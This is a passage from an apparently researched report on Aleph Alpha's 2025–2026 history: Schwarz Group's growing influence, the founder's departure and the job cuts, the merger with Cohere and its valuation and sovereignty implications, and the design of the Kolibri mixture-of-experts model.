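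Schwarz is also building an €11 billion data centre in Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin, according to Industriemagazin's *Lidl gegen die Tech-Giganten*. The cost is five times the yearly revenue of Schwarz Digits. CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial site, puts the capacity of a Schwarz data centre in Germany, presumably this one, at 100,000 AI chips. Aleph Alpha's own data centre, Alpha ONE, had 512 chips.

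Filling such a building with customers is hard. The larger Llama model that Aleph Alpha recommends for PhariaAI runs on four chips, so 100,000 chips could serve 25,000 organisations that each rented their own copy. Aleph Alpha had "30 to 40" customers in 2024. Training runs and the group's own needs would use some of the capacity, but Schwarz still had a reason to support any company that could bring German ministries and manufacturers to its cloud.

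### PhariaAI on STACKIT

On 26 May 2025, at a conference in Heilbronn, the two companies launched PhariaAI as a service on STACKIT. Customers had usually had to find servers and install the platform, but now they could rent everything from STACKIT, with the data in Germany. Andrulis said in Aleph Alpha's announcement that a cloud offering was often the best way to start quickly and cheaply.

STACKIT could already offer standard open models. PhariaAI added the document search, the developer tools and the assistant for staff. Bernd Wagner, STACKIT's chief executive, presented the partnership as part of a plan to turn the service into "a German hyperscaler", a cloud provider on the scale of the largest American ones. Aleph Alpha gained a sales channel and a host certified under BSI C5, a German cloud security standard that many public authorities ask for. Aleph Alpha was not certified itself,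 according to Europe Alternatives, a directory of European software suppliers.

The arrangement was riskier for Aleph Alpha than for STACKIT. A customer who found PhariaAI too expensive could rent a plain Llama model from STACKIT instead, and STACKIT would still earn money from the servers. The announcement promised that PhariaAI would include the new tokenizer-free models, which would give customers a better reason to pay for the platform. According to the announcement, a version based on Llama beat models ten times its size at German administrative tasks, but it gave no scores.

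Schwarz Digits' website, *Digitale Souveränität für Europa*, now lists Aleph Alpha in its product range, under "Data & AI", alongside the messaging app Wire and the American security firm CrowdStrike. A visitor could easily take Aleph Alpha for a Schwarz subsidiary.

### How much of Aleph Alpha Schwarz owned

In mid-January 2026 the business magazine *WirtschaftsWoche* put Schwarz's stake at just under 14% and Bosch's at about 6%, according to Heise's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*. On 28 January Schwarz announced plans to buy Bosch's shares, which would raise its stake to about 20%. The purchase still needed official approval, although Europe Alternatives writes in one place that the stake had already reached that level in January.

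These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim by Thomas Knüwer's source that all investors in the 2023 round together received about 20% of the company. Schwarz and Bosch alone held that much in 2026, but SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and others had also bought shares in the round. Either Knüwer's figure was too low or Schwarz had since bought shares from other owners. New shares issued in 2025 explain almost none of the difference, because they made up only 0.7% of the company.

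Schwarz did not disclose what it would pay Bosch. *Handelsblatt* put Aleph Alpha's latest valuation at around half a billion euros. At that valuation, a 6% stake would be worth about €30 million, less than 0.3% of the cost of the data centre in Lübbenau.

Andrulis remained the largest shareholder with 28%. German law requires at least three quarters of the votes cast to change the articles of a company like Aleph Alpha, so he could block such a change alone, while a shareholder with 20% normally could not. But Schwarz and Bosch had both received special rights when they invested, including vetoes on certain issues, and Schwarz would hold both sets if Bosch's rights came with its shares. German merger control usually applies once a buyer reaches 25%, but it also covers smaller stakes that bring significant influence over a competitor or business partner. The need for approval therefore suggests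 that Schwarz's influence exceeded its shareholding.

These percentages exclude the Dieter Schwarz Foundation's ten-year research grant. By early 2026, Aleph Alpha depended on Schwarz and the foundation for research money, cloud services and orders, even though Schwarz owned at most a fifth of the company.

### A second chief executive, then the founder's exit

Reto Spörri joined Aleph Alpha as co-chief executive on 24 July 2025. He had run Lidl's online shop and sat on a divisional board at Schwarz Digits. Ilhan Scheer, who had led the global AI product unit at the consultancy Accenture, became chief growth officer the same day. Aleph Alpha (2025) said it made the appointments because it needed to sell more now that PhariaAI was finished. Ramin Mirza, who had been responsible for customers, left. Andrulis called the change "the beginning of a new chapter" and planned to present the new team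 at a strategy day on 9 September.

The company postponed that event, then cancelled it, saying that its focus was "now on execution". In October Andrulis stepped down as co-chief executive, and Scheer was to succeed him on 1 January 2026. Aleph Alpha called this the next step in the reorganisation begun in July and said Andrulis would become "Chairman of the Board" and continue to support the team "with full energy". Carsten Dirks, the chief operating officer, also left, at his own request according to the company.

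The announcement included no statement from Andrulis, which was unusual for a founder's departure, and the press office did not provide one when *Handelsblatt* asked. The newspaper had the impression that Schwarz had pushed him aside. It also reported that Spörri had permission to hold a second job at Schwarz Group, which still paid him on top of his Aleph Alpha salary. Aleph Alpha did not answer the newspaper's questions. If the report is correct, Spörri had an obvious conflict of interest whenever Aleph Alpha negotiated prices with STACKIT. Still, a large shareholder can reasonably want its own experienced manager in a company that is losing money. Fortune reported that investors had discussed replacing Andrulis two years earlier, so Schwarz was probably not alone in doubting him.

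The post of chairman may also have carried little power. Heise describes the body as an advisory board, and in a company of this size and legal form its powers depend on what the shareholders have agreed. The DLD conference in Munich still introduced Andrulis as chairman in early 2026, but by the end of January several reports said he would not take up the post. He confirmed his departure to the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, saying "It hurts to leave the company behind," but he kept his shares.

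The German commercial register gives later dates for some of these changes. According to Europe Alternatives, it recorded Spörri as managing director on 3 November 2025, the end of Andrulis's term on 15 January 2026 and Scheer's appointment on 10 April. This need not contradict the company's account, because such appointments take effect when the shareholders decide on them, and the register records them afterwards.

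### What Andrulis did next

Andrulis had a new company within weeks. Its sole investor is the Munich consultancy Roland Berger, whose global managing partner, Stefan Schaible, also became the startup's chief operating officer. Roland Berger's *Jonas Andrulis launches new AI startup* (2026), published on 12 February, says the startup will build "collaborative AI" for industry. Andrulis argued that many companies get less from AI than they expected because nobody has connected it properly to their operations and decisions.

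In March Andrulis named the company CNTR, after "centaur chess", in which people and computers play as a team. Its AI agents are supposed to ask an expert when they are unsure instead of inventing an answer. Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha’s former CEO lures Apple engineer from US* (2026) quotes him as saying that most AI systems "are built to replace human labour" and that this is "a dead end". He hired Alejandro Molina, who had worked at Apple and Aleph Alpha, to lead the technology.

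CNTR's product is meant to work with whatever technology a customer already has, so Andrulis no longer needs a model of his own. He had founded Aleph Alpha to make Europe independent in AI development and then turned it into a company that could use other developers' models.

His biography on Tech Europe's speaker page for a June 2026 conference says that he raised "over €500 million" for Aleph Alpha. He can get near that sum only by counting the research grant and customers' orders. It also says that Stanford rated Aleph Alpha the most transparent commercial provider of AI models in the world, but Stanford's index had put the company in the top three, not first.

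### Fifty jobs and the money in the bank

The new management began to cut costs almost immediately. German media had reported on possible redundancies since December 2025, and in January Aleph Alpha confirmed that it would cut about 50 jobs. Eurofound, an EU agency that keeps a database of large job cuts, dates the announcement to 8 January and gives a total of 350 employees, which means about one job in seven would be cut. The company had grown from around 60 employees in November 2023 to over 300 by July 2025, perhaps partly because it absorbed two other German companies in 2025.

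Management said it wanted to focus on the areas with the best prospects, planned no further cuts of this kind, and thought the affected employees had done good work, according to *Aleph Alpha cuts around 50 jobs* (Nemitz, 2026). Insiders described a "radical overhaul" to *Handelsblatt*. Particle.news' *Aleph Alpha Cuts About 50 Jobs as Founder Leaves Planned Advisory Role* reports that some employees contested the dismissals, arguing that they amounted to a mass layoff. In Germany, an employer with 60 to 499 workers at a site must notify the employment agency before dismissing more than 25 of them within 30 days. Fifty dismissals at one site within 30 days would exceed that limit, but Aleph Alpha had offices in four cities.

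The accounts explain the hurry. Revenue had reached €41.5 million in 2025, but the loss had grown to €34.1 million, mainly because staff costs more than doubled. Aleph Alpha's balance sheet shows that its bank deposits fell from €92.8 million to €67.8 million over the year, even though shareholders had paid in another €4.3 million. Without that payment, the company would have used up about €29 million. At the same rate, the remaining money would last:

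67.8 / 29.3 ≈ 2.3 years

Aleph Alpha had no bank debt and could have paid its bills until about spring 2028. But it needed either a lot more revenue or new investors within two years.

The job cuts helped only a little. Staff costs of €32 million for 300 to 350 people come to roughly €100,000 each, so 50 fewer employees would save about €5 million a year. That leaves a loss of about €29 million. Purchased services took up 39% of revenue in 2025, so 61 cents of each additional euro would remain to cover it. If other costs stayed the same, the additional revenue needed to break even would be:

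29 / 0.61 ≈ €47 million

Aleph Alpha would have had to more than double its sales, to almost €90 million, without hiring anyone.

### Whether it could have remained independent

Management insisted that the company had a future of its own. It described the job cuts as a change of focus, not a retreat, and kept the goal of making European companies less dependent on foreign technology. It could point to the growth in revenue and to multi-year framework contracts with the Federal Employment Agency and with BWI, the IT provider of the German armed forces. The Bundestag Lobbyregister records no public grants above €10,000 in 2025, so Aleph Alpha's income from the state came from sales. According to Aleph Alpha, a new chief operating officer, Benjamin Oppl, and a new head of personnel, Lucie Prinz, started in January, appointments that a company expecting to close would not usually make.

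Industry observers had speculated for months that Schwarz would take over Aleph Alpha completely. Heise asked whether the company could still pursue European independence in AI or would become part of Schwarz's technology strategy. According to *NZZ*, Roth's summary of an article in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, some people saw Aleph Alpha's new role as a service provider for Schwarz as a setback, while experts saw a chance to build a European cloud industry.

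The critics had the better case. Aleph Alpha had no other backer that was customer, cloud partner and shareholder at once, even though Schwarz held only 14% of the company, half the founder's stake, and could not simply give it orders. The published accounts do not show how much of the revenue came from Schwarz's own companies. If it was a large part, a quarrel with Schwarz could have ended the company well before 2028.

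Schwarz could have kept Aleph Alpha independent for less money. The €500 million it promised to Cohere in 2026 would have covered losses at Aleph Alpha's 2025 level for more than 14 years. Schwarz evidently preferred a stake in a larger company with stronger models.

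## 2026, the merger with Cohere

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan to merge on 24 April 2026, two weeks after the first press reports of talks. They signed a binding agreement on 16 September, and on 29 October Cohere reached the first stage of a funding round that valued it at more than $20 billion. By early December, neither company seemed to have announced that regulators had cleared the merger or that it was complete.

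### From the Berlin announcement to the signed agreement

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, attended the companies' presentation of their plan in Berlin. The two had already announced a Canada-Germany Digital Alliance in December 2025. On 14 February 2026 they signed a declaration on AI at the Munich Security Conference and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, as the Government of Canada reported. Such declarations often lead to very little. Hemmadi (2026) points out in *Cohere’s Aleph Alpha deal sets the stage* that Ottawa has signed plenty of them, but Solomon told him that the merger was proof from the private sector that this one was more than words.

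In April the merger still needed approval from shareholders and the authorities. In late August the trade service *Tagesspiegel Background* expected the companies to finalise it soon, according to *Bericht* (2026), a German news item. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, then announced the signed agreement at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal. Cohere mentioned only "final regulatory approvals" as outstanding, so the shareholders had probably agreed by then.

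Cohere also published the main terms. The combined company will use the Cohere name worldwide, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and employ more than 1,000 people. It will keep Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, will become chief operating officer once the deal closes, and co-founder Samuel Weinbach will become chief research officer. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026) reports that Weinbach was asked on stage in Montréal whether the combined company could be a true rival to OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that it could, and that this was why the two companies were joining forces.

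Under German law, the deal may need approval from the Federal Cartel Office, which checks whether larger mergers harm competition, and from the economy ministry, which can examine purchases of German companies by non-EU buyers on security grounds. The security check probably matters more, because Aleph Alpha has framework contracts with the Federal Employment Agency and the armed forces' IT provider. A merger of two small companies is unlikely to worry a competition authority in a market led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

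Riehl reported in September that the companies expected to close the deal later in 2026. On 29 October, McLauchlan (2026) wrote in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* that Cohere was "in the final steps of acquiring" Aleph Alpha. No report of clearance or completion seems to have appeared by 5 December, so the two were probably still separate companies then.

### What Aleph Alpha's owners would get

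*Handelsblatt* reported in April that Cohere's shareholders would receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. *Handelsblatt* and the *Financial Times* both put the value of the whole at around $20 billion. These are press figures. The companies did not disclose a price when they announced the plan, as Mukherjee and Pasquini reported for Reuters. If the figures are right:

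value of Aleph Alpha's part = 10% × $20 billion = $2 billion

That value is on paper, because the owners would hold shares in a private company, which they can't sell on a stock exchange. If Aleph Alpha's ownership has not changed since January, founder Jonas Andrulis's 28% would become shares worth about $560 million. Schwarz Group's 20%, which includes the stake it planned to buy from Bosch, would become shares worth about $400 million.

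In January *Handelsblatt* had put Aleph Alpha's valuation at around half a billion euros, so the merger would more than triple it. The Next Web instead compares the deal with a very doubtful 2023 valuation of €2.7 billion, by which the company would have lost about a third of its value.

Most of the gain comes from a higher estimate of what Cohere is worth. Investors had valued Cohere at about $7 billion in September 2025. If its owners' 90% were still worth $7 billion, the whole would be worth:

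$7 billion / 0.9 ≈ $7.8 billion

Aleph Alpha's one-tenth share would then be worth about $0.8 billion. The remaining $1.2 billion depends on Cohere's share having been worth $18 billion by April.

The split can be compared with what each company brings. The revenue figure for Cohere comes from *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026). The employee numbers are estimates based on the announced total and Aleph Alpha's size after its job cuts.

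| Measure | Cohere | Aleph Alpha | Aleph Alpha's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last valuation before the merger | $7 billion | About €0.5 billion ($0.57 billion) | 8% |
| Shares in the combined company | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Revenue in 2025 | $240 million | €41.5 million ($48 million) | 17% |
| Employees | Around 700 | Around 300 | 30% |

Giving Aleph Alpha's owners a tenth of the merged company seems reasonable. The split is close to the ratio of the two companies' valuations and slightly generous to Aleph Alpha. Aleph Alpha contributes a larger share of the combined revenue than its owners receive of the merged company, but its revenue grew by only about a third in 2025, and it lost €34.1 million that year, while Cohere's revenue was growing much faster.

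This is in substance an acquisition that Cohere pays for with its own shares. Cohere keeps its name, and its shareholders keep nine tenths of the combined company. Its finance chief, Francois Chadwick, was fairly open about this when he told Mukherjee and Ersen (2026), "We are bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere". The Next Web suggests that the companies call it a merger because both governments need the word for political reasons. This is plausible, since a German minister can more easily celebrate a "Canadian-German champion", as Gomez called the combined company, than the sale of Germany's best-known AI developer to a foreign buyer.

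Two of Aleph Alpha's managers will hold senior posts in the merged company, and Weinbach will lead its research. Aleph Alpha's former owners will have only a tenth of the shares, however, so the managers will depend on the support of the other shareholders to keep their posts. A majority of shareholders can normally choose the board, which decides who runs the company.

As a shareholder in Aleph Alpha, Schwarz Group stood to gain from a high price for the company. But it was also going to invest in Cohere, and it runs STACKIT, the cloud service on which the combined company plans to sell its software. Unlike the other shareholders, Schwarz could therefore have accepted a lower price for its Aleph Alpha shares and made up the difference with business for STACKIT. There is no evidence that it did so, and the fairness of the split suggests that it did not.

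The future of Aleph Alpha's products is less clear. PhariaAI and Cohere's workplace platform North both include an assistant that searches a customer's documents, and customers can run both on their own servers, although The Next Web calls the companies "more complementary than overlapping". A company rarely maintains two such products for long. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, told Hemmadi in April that it was too early to say whether Cohere would keep Aleph Alpha's technology, and the two firms would spend the next few months "digging down into the code". An authority that had just trained its staff on PhariaAI would have good reason to ask about this before renewing its contract.

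### The Series E and the price of Cohere

Cohere is currently raising 7 billion Canadian dollars, or about $5 billion, in its Series E funding round. It completed the first close on 29 October, which means that some investors had made binding commitments while the company continued to look for others. Cohere calls the round the largest private financing ever raised by a Canadian technology company (Dina, 2026, *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E*).

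The valuation is $20.5 billion before the new investment and 35.7 billion Canadian dollars (about $25.5 billion) including all of it. Schwarz Group leads the round. The Canadian government, Bell Ventures and Bullhound Capital are new investors. Inovia Capital, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, had invested before.

Who would own the combined company after this? The answer requires some assumptions: that Cohere raises the full $5 billion, that all of it goes into ordinary shares, and that the $20.5 billion already includes Aleph Alpha. The existing owners would then keep 20.5 / 25.5, or about 80%, and would divide it 90 to 10:

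| Owner | New money | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's present shareholders | – | 72.4% |
| Aleph Alpha's present shareholders | – | 8.0% |
| Government of Canada | Up to $1.14 billion | 4.5% |
| Schwarz Group | About $0.6 billion | 2.4% |
| Other investors in the round | About $3.3 billion | 12.8% |

Aleph Alpha's owners would hold a smaller percentage of a company with more cash, so their shares would still be worth about $2 billion, or slightly more if the valuation covers only Cohere. Schwarz would own about 4%, including its Aleph Alpha shares, which is almost as much as the Canadian government but a small stake for the lead investor. This is a rough estimate because Schwarz is providing "structured financing", and the companies did not describe its terms when they announced it.

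Cohere also declined to say how much of the target investors had committed. Chadwick told Bloomberg the first close includes "most of it", which would mean at least $2.5 billion if he meant most of the full target. In September the *Globe and Mail* had reported talks about raising $2 billion to $3 billion. Cohere may since have found more demand than expected, or may have set a target it will not reach.

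#### Is Cohere worth it?

A valuation that nearly triples within 13 months sounds like a bubble, but Cohere's annual recurring revenue rose by almost as much, from about $150 million to around $400 million. The price investors paid for each dollar of it therefore hardly changed:

September 2025: $7 billion / $150 million ≈ 47

October 2026: $20.5 billion / $400 million ≈ 51

The $240 million in the comparison above fits between these two points if it describes the end of 2025. Deutscher calls it revenue for the year, while The Next Web calls it recurring revenue and mentions it alongside the September 2025 valuation. If Cohere had already reached $240 million by September, its reported growth of 165% would have taken it to about $640 million, and the new valuation would look much lower relative to revenue.

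Even so, 50 times recurring revenue is a high price, justified only if revenue keeps growing for years. Half a billion euros for Aleph Alpha had been only about 12 times its revenue.

Cohere's customer numbers are harder to interpret. According to Dina, they rose 20-fold in a year to 300, which implies that Cohere had about 15 customers in autumn 2025. If those customers paid $150 million a year in total, each paid about $10 million, compared with $1.3 million now. The count more likely covers only one product or one type of contract. Otherwise, the new customers pay much less than the old ones.

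#### Canada's money and its conditions

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the Canadian investment at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, on the first day of a Canada-EU summit. The government will buy shares for up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars, according to the University of Toronto's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*. Carney said the government would invest on a "commercial basis" alongside private investors, and that Canada now "has a stake" in Cohere's success.

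The Government of Canada (2025) had already finalised an investment in Cohere's 725 million dollar project to increase computing capacity in the country. The investment, finalised in March 2025, was worth up to 240 million Canadian dollars, or up to about a third of the cost. In June 2026 the government went further with a plan to take equity stakes in promising AI companies and create "national champions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026).

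In return, Cohere committed to keeping its headquarters in Canada and setting up research partnerships. It also plans to invest $1.2 billion in Canadian computing infrastructure, slightly more than the maximum the government will invest, so Canada has in effect asked Cohere to spend the public money at home. A purely commercial investor would have no reason to want this. Carney's "commercial basis" is still a fair description if it refers to the share price, since Canada is investing in the same round as Nvidia and Schwarz.

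### Why each party wanted the merger

Cohere wanted a faster way into Europe. Pineau told Hemmadi that new markets require engineers on site who can adapt the systems to local needs. Cohere already had some technical staff in Germany. Aleph Alpha adds about 300 people, along with contacts in ministries that a foreign company would need years to build. Cohere is particularly interested in German manufacturing and biotechnology, since its own customers are mostly in finance, telecommunications and IT.

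Cohere also gets researchers at a time when they are very expensive. Patrick Pichette of Inovia Capital, a Cohere investor, called Aleph Alpha's people "the best of the best". He has a financial interest in saying so, but Aleph Alpha's work on language models without tokenizers shows that it did employ capable researchers. Pineau said that Cohere should repeat this kind of deal if it went well. By October, before the merger had closed, Cohere had agreed to buy Aisle, a Czech startup that uses AI for cybersecurity. In South Korea and Japan, it had chosen to develop products with local partners instead.

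At its 2025 rate of spending, Aleph Alpha's cash would have lasted until about spring 2028, and the company had no realistic prospect of paying for a frontier model. The merger solved both problems, because the combined company has stronger models to sell and can raise billions. The timing also suited Aleph Alpha's shareholders, who could exchange their shares while investors were eager to buy into companies labelled sovereign AI.

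Schwarz wanted a bigger user of its data centres. Cohere can bring Schwarz's digital division customers that Aleph Alpha had struggled to find on its own. In Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026), the division's two heads call STACKIT the "technical backbone" of the alliance. They do not mention any promise by Cohere to use only STACKIT, and exclusivity would be a strange choice for a company with customers in Toronto and Tokyo.

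Both governments worried about how much they depended on American technology. Solomon described other countries' choice as "either a hyperscaler or hegemon", meaning the large American cloud companies or China. Wildberger said Germany needed a path different from America's, "through partnerships". The merger also helped each government with a more practical problem. Canada wanted Cohere, its national champion, to expand abroad while staying based in Canada. Germany had celebrated Aleph Alpha in 2023 and then watched it stop competing to build the largest models. The merger gave the German government an alternative to American suppliers that it could point to.

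#### The German government as a customer

The Next Web reports that the German government is to become an "anchor customer", a large and reliable buyer whose orders reassure investors and other customers. It considers this the most significant part of the deal. That judgment seems premature, because no contract or amount appears to be public.

Aleph Alpha's framework agreement with the Federal Employment Agency, one of Germany's largest authorities, is worth up to €19 million over a maximum of four years. That is about €4.8 million a year, or a little over 1% of Cohere's present recurring revenue. The German government would need about seven contracts of that size, all used in full, to account for a tenth of that revenue. The reputation that comes with such customers is probably worth more to Cohere than the revenue, especially in other European countries.

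Defence may be the quickest way to larger orders. Hemmadi reports that the German military already uses Aleph Alpha's technology, but he does not say what for. Cohere has been trying to sell to the Canadian Armed Forces and has signed a memorandum of understanding with the Swedish company Saab to work on AI for its GlobalEye surveillance aircraft.

Germany's digital ministry (BMDS) also works with France, the French developer Mistral and the German software company SAP on AI for public administration. According to the ministry, a board chaired by ministers from both countries will coordinate the two companies' contributions. The partnership is open to "additional European providers", so the merged Cohere would have to show that it is a European provider to join.

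### How sovereign the merged company would be

The merger's effect on Aleph Alpha's existing customers is a good test of the companies' claim to offer sovereign AI. Suppose a German authority already uses PhariaAI on STACKIT. Its files are on German servers, its supplier is German, and its model is probably Meta's Llama. The merger would leave the servers where they are and replace the German supplier with a Canadian one. It could also replace the American model with a Canadian one, if Cohere adds its own Command models to the product.

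#### Control over operation

The claim is strongest for how the models are run. ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse* notes that Aleph Alpha hosts its models entirely on European infrastructure, and Chadwick said that Cohere would commit to working with such infrastructure. Customers can also install Cohere's models on their own servers.

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew access to its most advanced models after the US Commerce Department used export controls against it, as the legal publication Lawfare later recounted. It restored access on 1 July. The withdrawal overshadowed Vivatech, a technology fair in Paris, according to AFP's *Europe risks ‘total irrelevance’ without sovereign tech*. A hospital that had built its record-keeping on those models would have had to find a replacement within days, while one with a model on its own servers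 could have carried on. But any German IT company can install Llama on a hospital's servers, so this isn't a reason to choose Cohere in particular.

The merged company has a real legal advantage over American suppliers, but it is easy to exaggerate. The US Cloud Act lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, even if the data is stored in Europe. The Next Web counts freedom from this law among the merged company's strengths. But a foreign firm that does enough business in the United States can also come under US jurisdiction, and Cohere has offices in New York and San Francisco and a strategic partnership with Microsoft. Customers who want certainty need an arrangement in which Cohere never holds their data, either by running the model on-premises or by running it on STACKIT with their own encryption keys.

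#### Control over ownership

The merger would reduce German ownership of Aleph Alpha. Its shareholders, not all of whom are German, would hold about 8% of the merged company after the full funding round. The rest would belong mainly to Canadian, American and other foreign investors. Gomez told AFP that without technology built on home soil, a country's data, industry and defence will be "what others allow". He was speaking about Europe's dependence on the United States, but a strict German reader could say the same about Germany's dependence on Cohere.

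It matters that the foreigners are Canadian. Canada is a democratic ally with its own reasons to resist American pressure, and the EU recognises Canada's privacy law for companies as adequate, which makes it easier to transfer personal data there. Most German officials would surely prefer a Canadian court order to a Chinese one. Their preference for a Canadian order over an American one might be weaker than the companies' advertising suggests, because Canada depends heavily on trade with the United States.

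In its September press release, Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". This could be the most important term in the agreement for Germany, but the phrase does not specify what the safeguards are or whom they bind, and Riehl's report on the agreement does not mention them. An internal policy would bind Cohere's managers only until the shareholders wanted to change it. A rule in the articles of a German subsidiary would be harder to change. A special share that allowed the German government to veto the closure of the Heidelberg research centre or the transfer of customers' data would also bind Cohere's future owners.

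Canada is in a stronger position than Germany. Cohere made its promises to Ottawa as part of an investment, so the Canadian government probably has a contract it can enforce. Cohere has not named Germany as an investor. Germany's best chance to get similar commitments is the approval process, because its economy ministry can attach conditions to a foreign purchase. Once the merger is complete, Germany's main leverage will be the orders it places with the company. The second headquarters in Berlin would help only a little, because a company can move managers much more easily than it can change which country's law governs it.

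#### Control over training

The two companies can train their own models, unlike a German authority that downloads Llama, but it is less clear whether they can do so without American help. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst once told The Logic that the company did not train its models in Canada because it could not get enough computing power there. It had used American infrastructure from Google and others. The data centre that Canada helped to finance was meant to bring some of this work to Canada, but CoreWeave, an American company, was to build it. According to BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre*, Gomez said that it would use Nvidia's latest chips.

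Nvidia is therefore both a shareholder and a supplier. Its shares are the smaller concern, because a minority investor normally can't decide where Cohere stores a ministry's files. The chips matter more because they are hard to replace. If the American government restricted their export, the machines already in Canada and Germany would keep running their models. But Cohere could not expand its data centres, and its models would fall behind within a year or two. Pichette's statement to Hemmadi that the merger might lead to "a non-U.S., non-China infrastructure for the world" is an exaggeration, because that infrastructure would depend on American chips.

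The same weakness affects nearly every other country that wants to be independent of the United States and China. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) cites Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who argues that these countries' share in the benefits of AI depends on computing power from supply chains that America and China mostly control. Two governments have more bargaining power over chips than one, and a larger company can place larger orders. If German procurement officials required suppliers to have European owners and to use chips from outside the United States and China, they would have almost nothing to buy.

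## October 2026, the Kolibri model

On 3 October 2026, 17 days after signing the merger agreement with Cohere, Aleph Alpha released Kolibri (German for "hummingbird"), a German and English language model that it had trained from scratch. The release was a surprise because two years earlier Jonas Andrulis had said that developing a new large language model was not worthwhile, and the company's own platform mostly ran on Meta's Llama. Kolibri is Aleph Alpha's first foundation model that businesses can download and use without a contract.

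*Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (Kumar, 2026) gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 18 June 2026, so the team was still training it about two months after the companies announced their plan to merge. Kumar, an IBM engineer with a friend on the Kolibri team, is openly enthusiastic, but his description stays close to the model card and the 189-page technical report. That report lists 66 authors, including Björn Deiseroth and Thomas Burns, who had worked on the tokenizer-free models and the GermanWeb dataset.

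### 384 experts, six at a time

Kolibri has 78.1 billion parameters but uses only 3.46 billion of them, or 4.4%, for each token. It is a mixture of experts with 50 layers. Each layer contains 384 small sub-networks, the experts, and one shared expert that processes every token. A component called the router gives each of the 384 a score for the token at hand and picks the six with the highest scores. In the usual form of this design, the layer then adds up the results:

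output = shared(h) + g₁ · expert₁(h) + … + g₆ · expert₆(h)

Here h is the token's vector, and the weights g come from the router's scores. For every token in every layer, the router selects six of the 384 experts, which allows about 4.3 trillion combinations. Kumar warns against imagining that one of the experts specializes in German law. Researchers who looked inside such models mostly found experts for patterns like punctuation or proper nouns.

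The size of an expert follows from the two totals, if the shared expert is as large as the others. A token skips 378 experts in each of the 50 layers, or 18,900 altogether, and these make up the difference between all the parameters and the active ones:

(78.1 − 3.46) billion / 18,900 ≈ 3.9 million parameters

The experts therefore hold about 76 billion parameters in total. Each token is processed by seven experts per layer, which together have only 1.4 billion parameters across the 50 layers. The other 2.1 billion active parameters, probably mostly for attention, are used for every token. Aleph Alpha could have doubled the number of experts with almost no increase in computation per token.

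At 2 operations per active parameter, Kolibri needs about 7 billion operations to write each token, half as many as Pharia-1 and a twentieth as many as Luminous-supreme. This saving matters more than it used to, because models like Kolibri can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users can set this reasoning to none, low, medium or high. Kolibri can write about 5,000 tokens with the computation that an ordinary model with 70 billion parameters needs to write 250.

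The design saves no memory for the parameters, because the next token may need any of the experts. Suppose the router picked at random. After 100 tokens, the share of a layer's experts that had been used at least once would be:

1 − (1 − 6/384)^100 ≈ 79%

If the router chose experts evenly, 99% of them would have been used after 300 tokens. Real routers choose less evenly, but a server that answers dozens of users at once still needs nearly all the experts all the time. Fetching them from slower storage would delay every answer.

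Kolibri's parameters take up about 78 gigabytes at one byte each. According to Le Fil IA's *Aleph Alpha lance Kolibri, un modèle MoE anglais-allemand en poids ouverts* (2026), they fit on a single Nvidia B200, B300 or H200 chip, or on two of the older H100s. Two chips cost about $35,000 a year at $2 per chip-hour, half as much as the four that Aleph Alpha recommends for the larger Llama model. Much of that difference comes from the one-byte format, which would shrink Llama too. The smallest Llama model in PhariaAI, which runs on half a chip, is still far cheaper for a small town.

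Large operators gain the most because they can spread the experts over many chips and send each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs, which keeps all the chips busy. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026), an article in the French trade press, credits the model with some efficiency when it runs on distributed infrastructure. Schwarz Group's cloud is closer to that kind of infrastructure than a server in a town hall is.

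### Cheaper long texts

Kolibri also makes attention more efficient. Normally, each time a model processes a new token, it scores every earlier token in every layer. It keeps the K and V vectors of those earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Both the computation and the cache grow with the length of the text.

In Kolibri they grow in only 10 of the 50 layers. The other 40 look at no more than the last 512 tokens. For a token that comes after 100,000 others, the number of tokens to look at, added up over the layers, is:

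full attention everywhere: 50 × 100,000 = 5,000,000

Kolibri: 10 × 100,000 + 40 × 512 ≈ 1,020,000

Kolibri therefore needs about a fifth of the attention scores and a fifth of the cache. After 2,000 tokens, roughly a letter of two or three pages, it would need two fifths, and for texts of up to 512 tokens there is no reduction.

The drawback is that most layers have no direct access to text far back in the document. When Kolibri processes page 90 of a contract, one of the 10 full layers has to retrieve a definition from page 1, and the windowed layers can then use it. Every fifth layer is full, so this can happen at several points in the model.

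The windowed layers track word order with rotary positional embeddings, as Luminous did, but the full layers have no positional encoding and match tokens mainly by content. This probably helps with texts longer than those in the training data, because a model trained only on shorter texts would not have learned to handle the rotations for longer distances, such as 500,000 tokens.

Kolibri handles 262,144 tokens natively, and Aleph Alpha tested it on up to 1,048,576. The native limit is about 640 pages of German at 2,000 characters per page, enough for a building code with all its commentary. *Ein Sprachmodell für lange Texte*, Gerke's article for German hardware enthusiasts, presented long texts as the model's main selling point. The model may still overlook a sentence on page 300, so an authority would want to test for this on its own files.

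### A training run that Aleph Alpha could afford

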